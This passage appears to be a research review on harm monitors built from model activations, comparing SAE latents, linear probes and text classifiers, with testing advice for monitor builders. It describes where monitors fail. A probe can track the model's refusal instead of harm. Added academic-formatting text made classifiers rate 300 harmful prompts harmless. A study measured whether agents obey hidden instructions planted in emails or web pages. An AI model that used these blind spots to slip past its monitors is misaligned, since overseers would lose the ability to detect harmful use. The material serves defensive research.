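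Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research, a lab that studies deception in AI models, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

### Monitors at matched false-alarm rates

AUROC can make a monitor look better than it will be at the threshold a team uses. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) compared 38 monitors at matched false-alarm rates in 15 open models. The monitors were linear probes, small neural networks and methods that compare a prompt's activations with average activations for different groups of prompts, and none of them used an SAE.

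The test used 2,248 requests, rewritten so that harmful ones looked more acceptable and harmless ones more alarming. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful requests and about 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. They then compared how many harmful requests each method caught.

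| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, a published monitor, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 23.9% |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard at the last token before the reply | 43.9% |

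The last result may overstate how well monitoring activations works, because just before the reply the activations also represent whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues separated refusal from harm by looking at requests that some models refused and others answered. A monitor's score had little to do with its own model's decision at the end of the request, but followed it closely at the last token before the reply. A monitor that reads this last token is therefore a poor safeguard against requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

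Part of the apparent gain came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched replies for standard refusal phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. The search had counted 135 sampled replies to harmful requests as answers, but only 13 of them gave harmful help.

All the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar data, so these scores don't help in choosing between them. They also give reason to be cautious about the nearly perfect linear probe in the DeepMind study. That probe did hold up on unfamiliar jailbreaks, perhaps because its training data included other jailbreaks and harmless wrappers, whereas Mishra and colleagues' training prompts seem to have been mostly plain requests.

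The results don't show how an SAE monitor would perform. But SAE latents are computed from the same activation vectors, so a latent chosen at the last token before the reply could also represent refusal instead of harm. Mean differences would not distinguish the two if the model refused most of the harmful training examples.

Monitors for AI agents can similarly confuse the presence of an attack with the agent's obedience to it. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied attacks in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions for the agent reading it. In Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained to separate unsafe runs from all others detected attacks perfectly, but predicted whether the agent would obey with an AUROC of only 0.63. None of the monitors in the study used SAEs.

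Sinha then trained a probe only on runs that contained an attack: 141 in which the agent obeyed the attack and 99 in which it did not. This probe predicted obedience before the agent acted with an AUROC of 0.853, and a word-based classifier trained on the visible text reached 0.855. The choice of training examples therefore mattered more than access to the model's activations.

### What developers have reported

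After the harmful-intent study and similar results elsewhere, Smith's team at Google DeepMind made basic SAE research a lower priority. The team still considers SAEs useful but expects linear probes to have many practical uses as low-compute monitors of advanced models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic likewise say a classifier on the original activations is a strong baseline and may be the better choice when accuracy matters most.

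Tillman and Mossing's recommendations depend on the available computing power. A developer with enough for extra computation on each text can ask the model whether the text contains the concept. With enough labelled examples, the developer can add that question to the text and train a probe on the resulting activations. This method worked well with little training data and transferred better than SAE probes did. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when the developer has enough computing power to train an SAE but not to run the model again on every text.

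These results come from research, not from monitors running on customers' conversations. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a much smaller model, trained specifically for moderation on other data, matched or slightly exceeded their best method. A developer with enough labelled data may therefore prefer a separate classifier and use activations mainly for what is hard to judge from text.

Newer methods describe activations in words. Natural language autoencoders, for instance, translate an activation vector into text and then try to rebuild the vector from the text. Sinha trained a classifier on these descriptions, but its predictions of obedience before the agent acted were barely better than chance (AUROC 0.57). Barez and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents that audited other models gained no clear benefit from current interpretability tools, including activation oracles, which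 are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

### Latents as tools for discovery

The case for SAEs is stronger when a team does not yet know what to look for, because a list of active latents can suggest a concept that the team would need to have labelled already to train a linear probe. Smith and colleagues found the question-mark problem this way and think they might otherwise have missed it. Because the fault is in the data, a team that has no SAE for the model it plans to monitor may still find it with an SAE for another model.

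Bricken and colleagues found a more consequential problem in Anthropic's synthetic data. A latent for instructions about academic formatting had a strong weight towards "harmless", because such instructions were more common in the harmless prompts. The researchers added text to 300 harmful prompts to activate this latent. Classifiers based on latents and classifiers based on the original activations then both rated almost all of these prompts harmless. Phrases chosen by looking at individual coordinates of the activation vector had much less effect.

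That comparison favours SAEs because single coordinates are a weaker alternative than a complete linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended in a full stop, while human-written texts more often ended in a space. The passages that an ordinary probe scored highest also pointed to punctuation. But a probe gives one combined score, whereas an SAE can list several unrelated patterns separately.

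Latents can also help to find wrong labels. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent often fired on ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical". They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the latent, from an SAE trained without labels, matched the majority verdict much more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels, including the wrong ones. Still, reading the sentences where the regression's predictions differed from the original labels revealed many of the same errors.

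Marks argues that SAEs may be most useful when a team knows about an unwanted pattern but cannot collect data that separate it from the intended concept. In an experiment on predicting professions from short biographies, Marks and colleagues identified latents related to gender and removed their influence without using gender labels. Later researchers found that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. The argument would still apply to a pattern that no list of words can capture.

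### Checks for a monitor's builder

A builder can locate some faults by training several probes on the same examples and comparing their scores on data from new sources.

| Comparison | Likely cause if the second score is lower |
|---|---|
| Original activations, then the SAE's reconstruction | The SAE does not reconstruct some of the relevant information |
| Reconstruction, then all latents | Overfitting, since the latents contain everything in the reconstruction |
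| All latents, then the chosen few | Splitting, absorption or a poor choice of latents |
| Familiar data, then new sources | Accidental patterns in the training data, or latents that respond only to certain wordings or languages |

The team should compare the monitor with alternatives, including a linear probe that can use every token, a classifier that reads only the text, and the model's own refusals. All of them should have the same training examples and false-alarm rate. If the text classifier does as well as the latents, the SAE adds computation without improving detection. The team should also record which token the monitor reads and check whether the monitor's score predicts harm among prompts that the model answers.

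In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents respond to a concept or to its usual vocabulary. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 latents that best separated text containing step-by-step reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, counting even small average increases.

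For the remaining latents, Ma and colleagues asked a language model to write counterexamples, both text without reasoning that activates the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that don't activate it. No latent passed all their tests. A safety team could do the same by inserting words typical of harmful requests into harmless ones, then rewriting harmful requests without those words. A latent that fails these demanding tests might still be useful alongside others, but the team would know not to describe it as a detector of harmful intent.

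The test set should also have enough examples of each known subtype. If a monitor catches all 60 examples of a subtype, the team can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. If it catches all 20 of 20, the team can only rule out miss rates above about 14% with the same confidence. Some sources, languages and kinds of jailbreak should appear only in the test set, because a random split would put similar prompts in both the training and test data.

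To set the threshold, the team needs a large sample of harmless texts of realistic length, including several types that are hard to distinguish from harmful ones. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless requests with alarming words, a linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Even with 10,000 harmless texts, a monitor that flags 10 could plausibly have a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

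A team with several monitors should count how often their false alarms coincide. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless texts would both flag about 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. If they both flag 50 in 10,000, they probably share a latent or respond to the same property of the text. The density-matched comparison for hubs can help find out which.

Testing has to continue after release. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE monitor can fail silently, because a latent that stops tracking its concept produces no error message. They recommend measuring performance on live data, testing against attackers who know how the safeguards work, and combining the monitor with safeguards based on the model's behaviour.

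Reading a random sample of unflagged texts is an inefficient way to find missed cases. If one text in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 68% of them, a sample of 10,000 unflagged texts will contain only about three harmful ones. The team would find more by reading texts that the monitor does not flag but a different kind of detector does. It can also regularly submit known harmful prompts, including examples of every subtype, to check that the monitor still flags them.
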